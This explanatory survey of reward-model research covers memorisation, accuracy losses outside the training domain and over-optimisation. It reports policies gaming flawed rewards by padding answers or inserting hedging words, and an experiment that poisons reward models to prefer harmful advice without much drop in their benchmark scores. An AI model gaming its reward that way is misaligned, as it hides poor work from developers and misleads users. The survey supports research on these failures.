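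The released model's hidden states effectively used about 23 independent directions on its training data and 34 on RM-Bench, while the penalised model's used between 33 and 34 on both. Ordinary training seems to have made the model represent its training data in fewer dimensions than it uses for other text.

### What reward models memorise

The training curves of Verhoeven and colleagues show that their reward models memorised something. To find out what, they used a measure called **counterfactual memorisation**, which compares how well models predict a label when they have trained on it and when they haven't:

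memorisation = average P(recorded choice), pair in training − average P(recorded choice), pair held out.

If models give the recorded choice an average probability of 0.9 after training on the pair and 0.4 without it, the pair's memorisation is 0.5. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, memorisation is only 0.02, because the models could predict the choice from other pairs. Memorisation can also be low because the models do badly in both cases, so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately.

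A 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 was trained as a reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets, with about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 English-language pairs from Community Alignment. Each pair was in 20 of its dataset's 25 subsets. Each subset contained either all of a person's labels or none of them, so a model trained without one of a person's labels could not learn their tastes from their other choices. A smaller set of runs on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter version gave strongly correlated results, with slightly more memorisation.

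To explain why some pairs were memorised more than others, Verhoeven and colleagues described each answer by 84 features, such as length, emotion and whether it refused the request, and added what the datasets recorded about users and conversations. They trained a small neural network to predict a pair's memorisation from these features and calculated how much each one contributed to the prediction. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment.

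**Reward models memorize pairs with a wide margin.** In PRISM, the margin is the difference between the scores a person gave to the two answers. The wider the margin, the better the models predicted the person's choice after training on the pair. On held-out pairs, the margin made little difference unless it was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation. They think a reward model should learn general rules for obvious cases and memorize only close ones. These models instead seem to have lowered their loss by raising the predicted probability of the chosen answer in pairs that were already clear, as one would expect from a loss with no minimum.

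I would expect part of this result from the setup, however.

 

The loss for PRISM included each pair's margin, a technique from Llama 2, whose developers found that it helps with clearly separated pairs. This gave the models direct information about the margin, but only for pairs they trained on. Community Alignment doesn't record margins, so the researchers estimated them from prompts that several people had answered. The link between these estimates and a model's fit is partly arithmetic. When people make opposite choices on the same pair, no model can give both choices a high probability, so any model will fit contested pairs worse than agreed ones. A wide margin also shows how sure a person was, which is different from how easy the choice is to predict.

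**They learn patterns that come from how the dataset was made.** In PRISM, which language model had written each answer had the largest average influence on memorisation, nearly twice that of the margin. The reward models weren't given this information, so they must have picked it up from the style of the answers. They learned to score certain language models' answers higher, much as the participants did. When a participant preferred an answer from a usually unpopular language model, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it.

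This shortcut is reasonable, since some language models write better answers than others. But it doesn't help when both answers come from the same model, as they do when a developer compares several answers from one policy. The reward models did noticeably worse on such pairs, even in their own training data.

In Community Alignment, where one language model wrote every answer, the characteristics of the users mattered more. The reward models did much worse on held-out choices by people with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or choice of topics, but nearly all of its members had joined in a second wave of recruitment, intended to include more people with less education. The researchers concluded that the models had memorised patterns created by how the project recruited people. This is less certain than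 the result on writers, because education and recruitment wave overlap so closely that their effects are hard to separate. The models may instead have done worse because the group had different preferences.

**The models rely more on length and compliance to predict preferences for unseen pairs.** In PRISM, the length and complexity of answers influenced predictions more than twice as much for held-out pairs as for training pairs. The models predicted unseen choices well when the preferred answer was longer, but had to memorise the exceptions. They also easily predicted preferences for answers that complied with the request, but did much worse when the participant had preferred a refusal. A separate analysis, which found features automatically as Movva and colleagues had done, gave consistent results. The most heavily memorised pairs in PRISM tended to have very brief preferred answers, sometimes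 a single word.

Sycophancy did not follow the same pattern. Its measures had little influence overall, and the models did worse on held-out pairs in which only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing without question. The models' default was therefore not a general preference for accepting the user's view.

This third conclusion has the best support, because it fits both the account of shortcuts above and the length preference that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in public reward models. But all three conclusions rest on associations. Verhoeven and colleagues did not change a feature and retrain, so a feature that seems important may only accompany the real cause. The estimates are also noisy, because each pair had five held-out runs, and only two for the larger model.

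The training method could have raised or lowered the amount of memorisation. The researchers trained a number of parameters equal to only about 2% of the model's total, using a technique that earlier studies link to less memorisation than full fine-tuning. They also made three passes over the training data, which probably increased memorisation. Most developers make only one pass, and the researchers did not report how much their models had memorised at that point. Both of their base models were also smaller than those behind many public reward models.

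## How much accuracy is lost outside the training domain?

A reward model's shortcuts reduce its accuracy when the prompts, the model that writes the answers, the task, the grading format or the annotators change. Measured losses range from about two percentage points to near-total failure. The effect of new annotators is the hardest to isolate, because a new group of annotators usually comes with a new dataset.

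### Judges fine-tuned on another model's grades

Some of the largest losses occur in fine-tuned judges. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu et al., 2024) compared four of them with GPT-4. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to choose between two answers, Prometheus to score a single answer, and Auto-J to do both. The training grades came from GPT-4 for JudgeLM and Prometheus, from GPT-3.5 for PandaLM, and from people for Auto-J.

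On their own test sets, most of the judges came close to GPT-4 or beat it. JudgeLM was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4, and Auto-J was right 53.6% of the time, compared with 56.9% for GPT-4. PandaLM was further behind, at 69.0% against GPT-4's 75.8%. Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference grades, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4's scores. But GPT-4 also wrote the reference grades for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, so those tests measured how well the two judges reproduced GPT-4's grading, which they had been trained to do.

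Elsewhere GPT-4 was well ahead. The table gives accuracy, with the range across judges and test sets.

| Test | Fine-tuned judges | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs of answers | 53.0–70.0% | 93.5% |
| Pairs in which the worse answer looks better | 16.5–46.8% | 64.2–76.6% |
| Conversations with several turns | 48.7–55.2% | 66.9% |
| Spotting invented facts | 44.5–63.1% | 72.0–84.5% |
| Choosing the safer answer | 57.0–86.9% | 98.8% |

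In the second row, one answer follows the user's instruction and the other is more fluent or longer. The judges were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, so they were systematically choosing the more polished answer.

Accuracy fell most when the grading format was new to the model. When Prometheus had to choose between two answers, it got 24.6% of JudgeLM's test right. When it scored each answer separately and the scores were compared, it got 54.2%, so the format alone accounted for about half of the accuracy gap between Prometheus and JudgeLM. Accuracy fell much less when the dataset was new but the format was familiar. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM was nearly as accurate as PandaLM (68.2% against 69.0%), and Auto-J was more accurate (72.2%).

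The judges had also become worse at following instructions. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their old output format even when asked to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. Telling Auto-J and Prometheus to judge only factual accuracy or toxicity made little difference to their results, but a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into task-specific classifiers. To test this, they trained three new judges on the same data: a chat model with 7 billion parameters that wrote out its verdict, the same model with a classifier's output layer, and DeBERTa, a text classifier about 20 times smaller. On JudgeLM's test, their accuracies were 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, and their verdicts were much more similar to one another's than to GPT-4's. However, DeBERTa fell well behind on Auto-J's test, probably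 because many of the texts exceeded its maximum input length.

The ability to write therefore barely improved accuracy on familiar data. This fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it, because all three judges would also get similar results on an easy test.

### Do newer judges have the same problem?

All four judges were based on Llama models from 2023. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained newer judges based on Llama 3.1 and two Mistral models to test whether a judge stays accurate when the models it grades improve. Each pair they used contained a correct and an incorrect solution to a difficult mathematics problem, both by the same model. One set of solutions came from weaker, mostly older models that solved 17–26% of the problems, and the other came from stronger models that solved 42–50%.

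Every judge trained on the weaker models' solutions was less accurate on the stronger models' solutions. With one exception, the judges trained on the stronger models' solutions were also less accurate on the solutions they weren't trained on. So the judges lost accuracy because the solutions were unfamiliar, not because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot.

Retraining with DPO on the stronger models' solutions raised accuracy by up to 7.6 points for a judge with 24 billion parameters and 4.3 points for one with 8 billion. Ordinary fine-tuning on example verdicts produced only small gains. The larger judge must have originally lost less than 7.6 points, because after retraining it was more accurate on the stronger models' solutions than the old judge had ever been on the weaker models' solutions.

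Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on even new questions from the same collection of problems than on new solutions to problems they had trained on, and the largest judge lost the most accuracy. This may be partly because a judge that has memorized a problem's answer can mark a new solution without checking the reasoning.

These losses are much smaller than those in the 2024 study, but the test was also narrower. Singh and colleagues kept the grading format fixed and did not move their judges from one subject collection to another. Their results show that newer judges still lose accuracy on new questions and answers, but not whether they still fail when the format changes.

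### New prompts and new answers

For reward models that output a score, the most cited figure is a fall in accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%, reported in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023). They tested a small public reward model on pairs of English summaries like those it had trained on, then tested it again with the source texts, the summaries or both machine-translated into French, Spanish and German.

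| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The reward model's accuracy fell by 6.6 points on unfamiliar summaries, but by only 2 points on unfamiliar prompts. Its confidence also became less reliable on unfamiliar summaries, as measured by calibration error, the average difference between how confident the model was and how often it was right. Poor translation may explain some of the lost accuracy, because it can remove the difference that made one summary better.

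Liu and colleagues attribute the 65.7% to replacing words at random, but LeVine and colleagues did that in a separate experiment. They inserted, deleted and replaced growing numbers of words in the summaries. When they changed only a few words, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. Its confidence also fell once they changed many words. Answers slightly unlike the reward model's training data may therefore be more dangerous than very different ones, which matters because a policy's answers gradually drift away from that data during training.

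Even random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected. This suggests that the reward model's scores depended mostly on the summaries themselves rather than on how well they matched the source.

Such shifts are also hard to detect from the rewards. LeVine and colleagues built a detector that uses the size of the two rewards in each pair. Given one pair of translated summaries and one pair in English, it ranked the translated pair as less familiar about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For translated prompts, it did so 63% of the time. The study covers one task and one reward model, a small one by current standards, so the ranking of the accuracy losses is more likely to hold elsewhere than their exact size.

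### Using the policy as its own reward model

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model. Its implicit reward has the same form as the one by which Christian and colleagues compared base models:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where π is the policy after DPO, π_ref is the policy before it, and β is again the price of moving away from the starting policy. An answer earns a high reward if training made it more likely. Some developers use this reward to label new pairs for another round of training, which saves them from training a separate model.

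Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models. They trained both kinds on one of three preference datasets and tested them on that dataset and five others. The explicit model did better in 52% of comparisons on familiar data and 95% on unfamiliar data, where the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. These accuracy figures appear to measure the gap between the two kinds of model, so they don't include any accuracy that both lost on unfamiliar data.

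The difference affected further training. After one round of DPO, a 2-billion-parameter policy had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. Two more rounds raised this to 13.9% when an explicit reward model supplied the labels, but only to 11.1% when the policy's own implicit reward did.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the gap to the way each kind of reward responds to training. They assumed for the mathematics that the hidden states stay fixed. One training step on a pair then changes an explicit model's reward for some other answer by

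η · g · h(other) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected)),

where h is an answer's hidden state, η is the size of the training step and g is the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice. The other answer's reward rises if its hidden state points more towards the preferred answer than the rejected one. Hidden states represent meaning fairly well, so the two answers need not share any words.

An implicit reward is a sum over an answer's tokens, and the possible tokens at each position compete for probability. If training makes "certainly" more likely at the start of an answer, it makes "absolutely" less likely there, although the two words mean nearly the same thing. Training that raises the reward of one answer can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase.

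Razin and colleagues prove that in the simplest case, where every answer is a single token, the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate at comparing tokens absent from the training answers. Training changes the scores of the tokens in those answers, which raises or lowers the probability of all other tokens by the same factor, so any two unseen tokens keep equal rewards. An explicit reward model can rank unseen tokens correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

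An experiment with small language models produced an even worse result. The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds were 100% accurate on those wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate, so they almost always preferred the disagreement.

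The researchers tested another explanation, that implicit rewards perform poorly because the policy must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, which is much easier than finding one. The implicit reward was correct on 99.3% of new cases, slightly more than the explicit model, even though its policy produced no correct routes.

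With ordinary chat data, explicit models again did better on paraphrased and translated answers, though they also lost some accuracy. On mathematics and code, implicit rewards did as well or better. This fits poorly with the 95% figure from Lin and colleagues, but their tests mostly moved between collections of chat and summaries, where the wording probably changes more than the skill required. Implicit rewards seem to lose more accuracy than explicit models when the wording changes, but not in every new domain.

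### New datasets and new annotators

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others meant to record the same quality. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with different prompts, answers and sources of labels. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's labels. Researchers use this method to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A teacher model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned from the original labels in half of a dataset, then labelled the other half for a student model with 8 billion parameters.

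Students often beat their teachers on the dataset the students had trained on, but not reliably on other datasets. One student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 1.48 points more accurate than its teacher on that data, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another harmlessness dataset. A second student did well on its own training dataset but was slightly worse than its teacher on Anthropic's.

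These differences are small, but others were large and went in the opposite direction. In one method, the student's base model first writes principles for judging the answers. A student trained this way on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, beat its teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic's data and 6.25 points on UltraFeedback, but was 15.67 points worse on HelpSteer3 itself. Accuracy on the training dataset was a poor guide to accuracy on the others. But all these figures compare a student with its teacher, so they don't show how much accuracy the student lost when it was tested on a different dataset.

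Le and colleagues suspected something like the feature distortion described earlier, so they added a penalty for moving the student's hidden states away from the base model's. This gave the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, which supports their suspicion without confirming it. Even with the penalty, one student was 2.61 points worse than its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

This study changed the annotators along with everything else, so it can't isolate their effect, but two earlier results give a rough idea of it. The InstructGPT reward models lost only 2.8 percentage points of accuracy on annotators left out of training, who had the same instructions as the rest. The harmlessness-only reward model of Siththaranjan and colleagues did no better than guessing on helpfulness, though the prompts differed as well. Changing the annotators seems to reduce accuracy only slightly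 unless the new ones judge by different criteria, in which case the loss is large.

### A harmful preference that spreads

In the cases so far, reward models failed to carry something useful into a new domain, but they can also carry something harmful into it. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned two strong public reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance. Each pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice, with the harmful advice labeled as preferred. They then tested the models on eight fields, including law, careers and home safety, using pairs written by a different language model.

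Before this fine-tuning, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful answer higher. After training on medicine, it did so in 86.0% of pairs from the seven other fields, and after training on finance, in 97.3%. Its overall RewardBench 2 score, originally 83.8, fell by only 5.3 points after training on medicine and 4.8 after training on finance. Both scores were still higher than the other reward model's score before any tampering.

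The preference for harmful answers spread unevenly. On open-ended questions, such as which historical figures to invite to dinner or how to make money quickly, the model preferred the harmful answer in 16.9% of pairs after training on medicine and 36.9% after training on finance. Most of these cases came from questions that resembled requests for advice.

Some of the damage came from narrow fine-tuning itself. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the same model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the more polite answer preferred. It then scored harmful advice above sound advice in 9.5% of all test pairs and 22% of the medical ones. The average reward gap in favour of sound advice shrank from 37 to 3.

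The hidden states changed in a similar way. After either kind of training, the angle between the hidden states for sound and harmful advice fell from 27.6° to about 4°, so the reward model represented the two much more alike. Only the harmful labels then turned the hidden states so that harmful advice scored higher.

When the researchers trained the underlying language models on the same harmful pairs with DPO, these changed less than the reward models had. The Llama model's preference for harmful answers rose from 24.8% to about 70%, and the Qwen model's from 22.5% to about 30%. The comparison is imperfect because a language model has no reward, so the researchers had to use the probabilities of the answers instead. The result does fit the theory of Razin and colleagues that an explicit reward model generalises through meaning. This helps it recognise a paraphrase, and could also make it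 apply a harmful preference in a new field.

Nobody would choose such labels by accident, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary annotator error. It is more relevant to developers who download a reward model from a public site, since someone could have tampered with it. The benchmark's safety score fell by 11.0 points after the medical training, but a developer would need the original model to notice the drop, because the score still looks respectable on its own.

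### Where reward models transfer well

More encouragingly, Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on the stronger models' solutions graded the weaker models' solutions about as well as judges trained on the weaker models' solutions, and sometimes better. A developer can therefore replace an old judge with one retrained on stronger models' solutions and lose little accuracy in grading the weaker models.

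Liu and colleagues collect more examples from process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. One trained on mathematics also worked in physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history. Others trained on easy mathematics were still useful on hard problems. Choosing the final answer by a vote across solutions, weighted by their reward model scores, beat an unweighted vote by 8 to 10%. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on easy problems reached 34.0% accuracy on the hard ones, compared with 31.4% for imitating solutions to problems of all difficulties.

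These successes are consistent with the losses, because a reward model can be less accurate on harder problems and still be accurate enough to improve on voting. Transfer also seems to depend on whether the new domain needs the same skill, since checking a calculation is similar in mathematics and physics but is little use in history.

Generative reward models may also transfer better. Liu and colleagues report one comparison between a generative reward model and one that gave only a score. Both had the same base model and had trained on mathematics, and each picked the best of 32 answers to physics questions. Accuracy was about 73% with the generative model and 64% with the other.

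### What a benchmark score can show

RewardBench 2 uses new prompts from people instead of prompts from existing tests, so a reward model is less likely to have an inflated score from training on them. The new prompts may not prevent the larger inflation that occurs when a developer's own policy writes in a style that no answer in the benchmark resembles. In the translation experiment, unfamiliar answers lowered accuracy three times as much as unfamiliar prompts did.

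The benchmark also contains shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns as short computer tests, such as whether an answer contains more than a certain number of list items. They kept those that were associated with the labels in two separate parts of the data. In the safety questions, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, which predicted the label every time it appeared. Markdown headings helped predict the label in the factual questions, and a teacher-like opening did so in the mathematics questions. They kept none of the 95 candidate patterns for the questions about following precise instructions.

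A reward model could therefore score well on safety partly by recognising the wording of a refusal. This might explain why Puri and Prakash's models kept most of their safety score while preferring harmful advice in the researchers' own test pairs, where both answers gave advice and neither refused. But Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these patterns. In their work on other text classifiers, some models ignored patterns that predicted the labels well, so a reward model may not use a shortcut just because a benchmark contains one. Such patterns can also penalise a common bias. In the part of RewardBench 2 about staying on topic, the rejected answers tend to be longer and more heavily formatted, so a reward model that favours long answers would lose points.

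Even an uninflated benchmark score may not predict how useful a reward model will be. Liu and colleagues cite a study that compared reward models' scores on the original RewardBench with how well they picked answers in best-of-n sampling. The rank correlation (1 means identical orderings) ranged from −0.4 to 0.4 across the tests. For another benchmark, it ranged from 0 to 0.7. Liu and colleagues also ran their own experiment with six process reward models. One with middling scores for finding errors came first in four of six practical tests, and the ranking changed with the policy that wrote the answers. To know how a reward model will perform with a particular policy, a developer has to test it on that policy's answers.

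## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a flawed reward?

Training moves a policy's answers towards higher rewards and away from the answers that annotators compared. An answer can earn a high reward because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training favours both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over its comparison data and still mislead a policy, because optimisation concentrates on the answers where the reward is too high.

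Suppose the reward equals an answer's true quality plus a random error that averages zero, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer draws 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, that reward will be about 4.6 points above average. Half of this is quality and half is error, so the reward model overrates the chosen answer by about 2.3 points, even though its rewards for all 1,000 are accurate on average.

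When the reward model's error correlates with a recognisable trait, the policy learns that trait, as the earlier covariance result predicts. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of over-optimisation to a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

In the example with random error, true quality also rises by 2.3 points. Half the effort is wasted, but the answers still get better, so random error of this kind can't explain why answers eventually get worse.

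### The gold reward model

Measuring a policy's true quality throughout training would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" reward model, treating its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

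The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold reward with two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold reward improves at first, and β how fast the improvement wears off. This β is unrelated to the β that set the penalty for moving or the strength of optimisation. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

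Both curves were fitted to data rather than derived from theory, and the second can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the first curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then successfully used it to predict results for n up to 60,000.

Best-of-n moves a policy only a little, even when n is large. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward also began to fall at a far larger divergence, so the safe distance differs between the two methods.

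Gao and colleagues explain the curves with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Random error in the proxy makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, which lowers α. They expect the later fall, represented by β, to come mainly from answers unlike the training data, such as ones so long that the extra length no longer helps. This is an interpretation, since they didn't test which errors caused the fall.

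Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of all sizes, and the larger ones did better because their β was smaller. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't change it.

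Two other results were less expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy any sooner. The KL penalty, which is normally used to restrain training, raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so its effect on the gold reward was the same as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the KL penalty may depend heavily on their training settings.

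Their formula also predicts that the final gold reward would rise by βd log k if developers collected fresh labels and trained a new reward model k times during policy training. This assumes that α and β stay the same each time and that the distances are additive. They did not test this prediction.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and the policy learns about these rewards only from M comparisons. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

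σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further can't raise this ceiling, and the policy risks fitting the proxy's errors. With 100,000 comparisons and p at 1%, that happens at a KL divergence of about 7.6.

The ceiling rises very slowly with more data. Even if p were 1, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 37%.

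The model assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside it. A real reward model learns about other answers through shared features, which p only roughly approximates. Aouad and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment like Gao's, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew up to 8,192 answers to each test prompt and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

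With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. But a curve based on log M fit almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The researchers also used no reinforcement learning and only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy.

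### Do people see the same fall?

In these experiments, the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so annotator bias could not count as an error. If the gold model scored long answers too highly, longer answers would have counted as better. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their main limitation is leaving out the mismatch between labels and what people actually want. The fall they measured comes from the proxy's failure to reproduce the gold model's labels, and biased labels would add to it. A gold model may also give the wrong scores to the strange answers that appear late in training, when accurate scores matter most.

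*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and varied the KL penalty to get different amounts of optimisation. Human annotators then compared the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, annotators liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the annotators' preferences. The most heavily optimised summaries were long, poor and full of odd phrasing, though they still gave the gist of the post.

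So the rise and fall isn't caused by using a model as judge. However, the human experiment covers only one task and an early version of the reward model, and it doesn't show whether Gao's formulas would fit human judgements.

This fall also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold reward. Generative reward models that reason before answering do better on held-out labels, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work in which this advantage shrank and often reversed during policy training.

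### When the policy learns to write more

When a reward model is biased toward long answers, a policy can make most of its apparent progress by writing longer ones. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies on three datasets. The labels came from human annotators for WebGPT, a set of long answers to general questions, and from user upvotes for Stack Exchange, a set of technical questions and answers. For RLCD, a set of conversations, a language model wrote the preferred and rejected answers under different instructions, such as to be unhelpful.

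To separate length from everything else, the researchers sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. They also trained a second set of policies on a reward that ignored content:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |,

which is highest when the answer is exactly L tokens long. They set L to between 120 and 250, depending on the dataset. The win rates in the table are against the policy before reinforcement learning.

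| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training on the learned reward | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

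On WebGPT and RLCD, most of the gain in reward came from longer answers. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain remained when answers of similar length were compared, but this figure is unreliable because the policy's answers had become so long that few fell in the same length band as an answer from before training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. On Stack Exchange, answers were already near the maximum length, so the policy had less to gain from lengthening them.

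The length reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. Language models simulating annotators decided the win rates, and Singhal and colleagues caution that these judges may themselves favour length. Such a bias can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than training on the length reward but won much less often. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty led the policies to reach the target length by adding description instead of repetition. Without the penalty, the length reward's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

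The trained policies may therefore have improved in real ways. The more troubling result is that the reward models, after learning from tens of thousands of comparisons, were hardly more useful for training policies than a token count.

The WebGPT labels favoured longer answers only mildly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 55.7% of them, but the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training and found that the reward model's confidence stayed low on most of them. Its confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer, as did the great majority of its confident mistakes. One would expect this pattern if length were easier to learn than quality.

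These reward models were weak by current standards, with accuracies between 61.5% and 80%. Length also mattered less in the summarising project, where people were the judges. Adjusting for length lowered the rate at which annotators preferred the policies' summaries by about five percentage points, and they still preferred the largest policy's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time. How much of a policy's improvement comes from longer outputs seems to depend on how much else the reward model has learned.

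### Different scores for equally good answers

A reward model can rank every good answer above every bad one and still be exploitable. Suppose good answers score one point higher than bad ones on average, and irrelevant features such as tone raise or lower each score by up to half a point. The model still ranks good answers above bad ones, but two equally good answers will typically differ by about a third of a point. Once the policy answers every question well, it can raise its reward only through those irrelevant features.

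*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this oversensitivity. In one example, a popular reward model from the Skywork project scored answers to a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. It gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing that year. The two correct answers are 18 points apart, and one scores below the wrong answer.

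The researchers used RewardBench 2 questions with several correct answers to measure how common this is. They counted two rewards as equal if the difference was at most 10% of the spread for that question. Four public reward models scored correct answers above wrong ones in 93% to 99% of pairs, but gave different rewards to equally good answers in 55% to 65% of pairs. The second range depends on the 10% tolerance and on the doubtful assumption that all the wrong answers to a question are equally bad.

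Common reinforcement learning methods typically compare each answer's reward with a baseline, such as the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, and rescale the difference. If every answer in a group is correct, any differences in reward come from irrelevant features, and rescaling can give them as much influence on training as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether a policy would exploit this. They built preference data in which most pairs had one answer that followed the user's instructions and one that didn't. In the remaining pairs, both answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They trained reward models on data in which these hedging pairs made up 10% or 20% of the total, then trained policies on the rewards.

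At first, the policies got better at following instructions. As training continued they got worse, and when 20% of the pairs were about hedging, they also filled their answers with hedging words. After 32 training steps, one policy gave a casino as the answer to a riddle, with a little hedging. By step 112, it was inserting "possibly" where the word made no sense. When 10% of the pairs were about hedging, the policies still lost some accuracy, but their hedging was less obviously excessive. The researchers chose hedging because it would be easy to learn, so the experiment shows that a minority preference can take over but doesn't measure how often that happens.

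Their remedy is to round the rewards. They run the reward model four times on each answer with a few of its connections switched off at random, use the variation to estimate how uncertain the reward is, and give the same whole-number reward to answers that probably don't differ. In the hedging experiment, this kept instruction-following high and limited the hedging.

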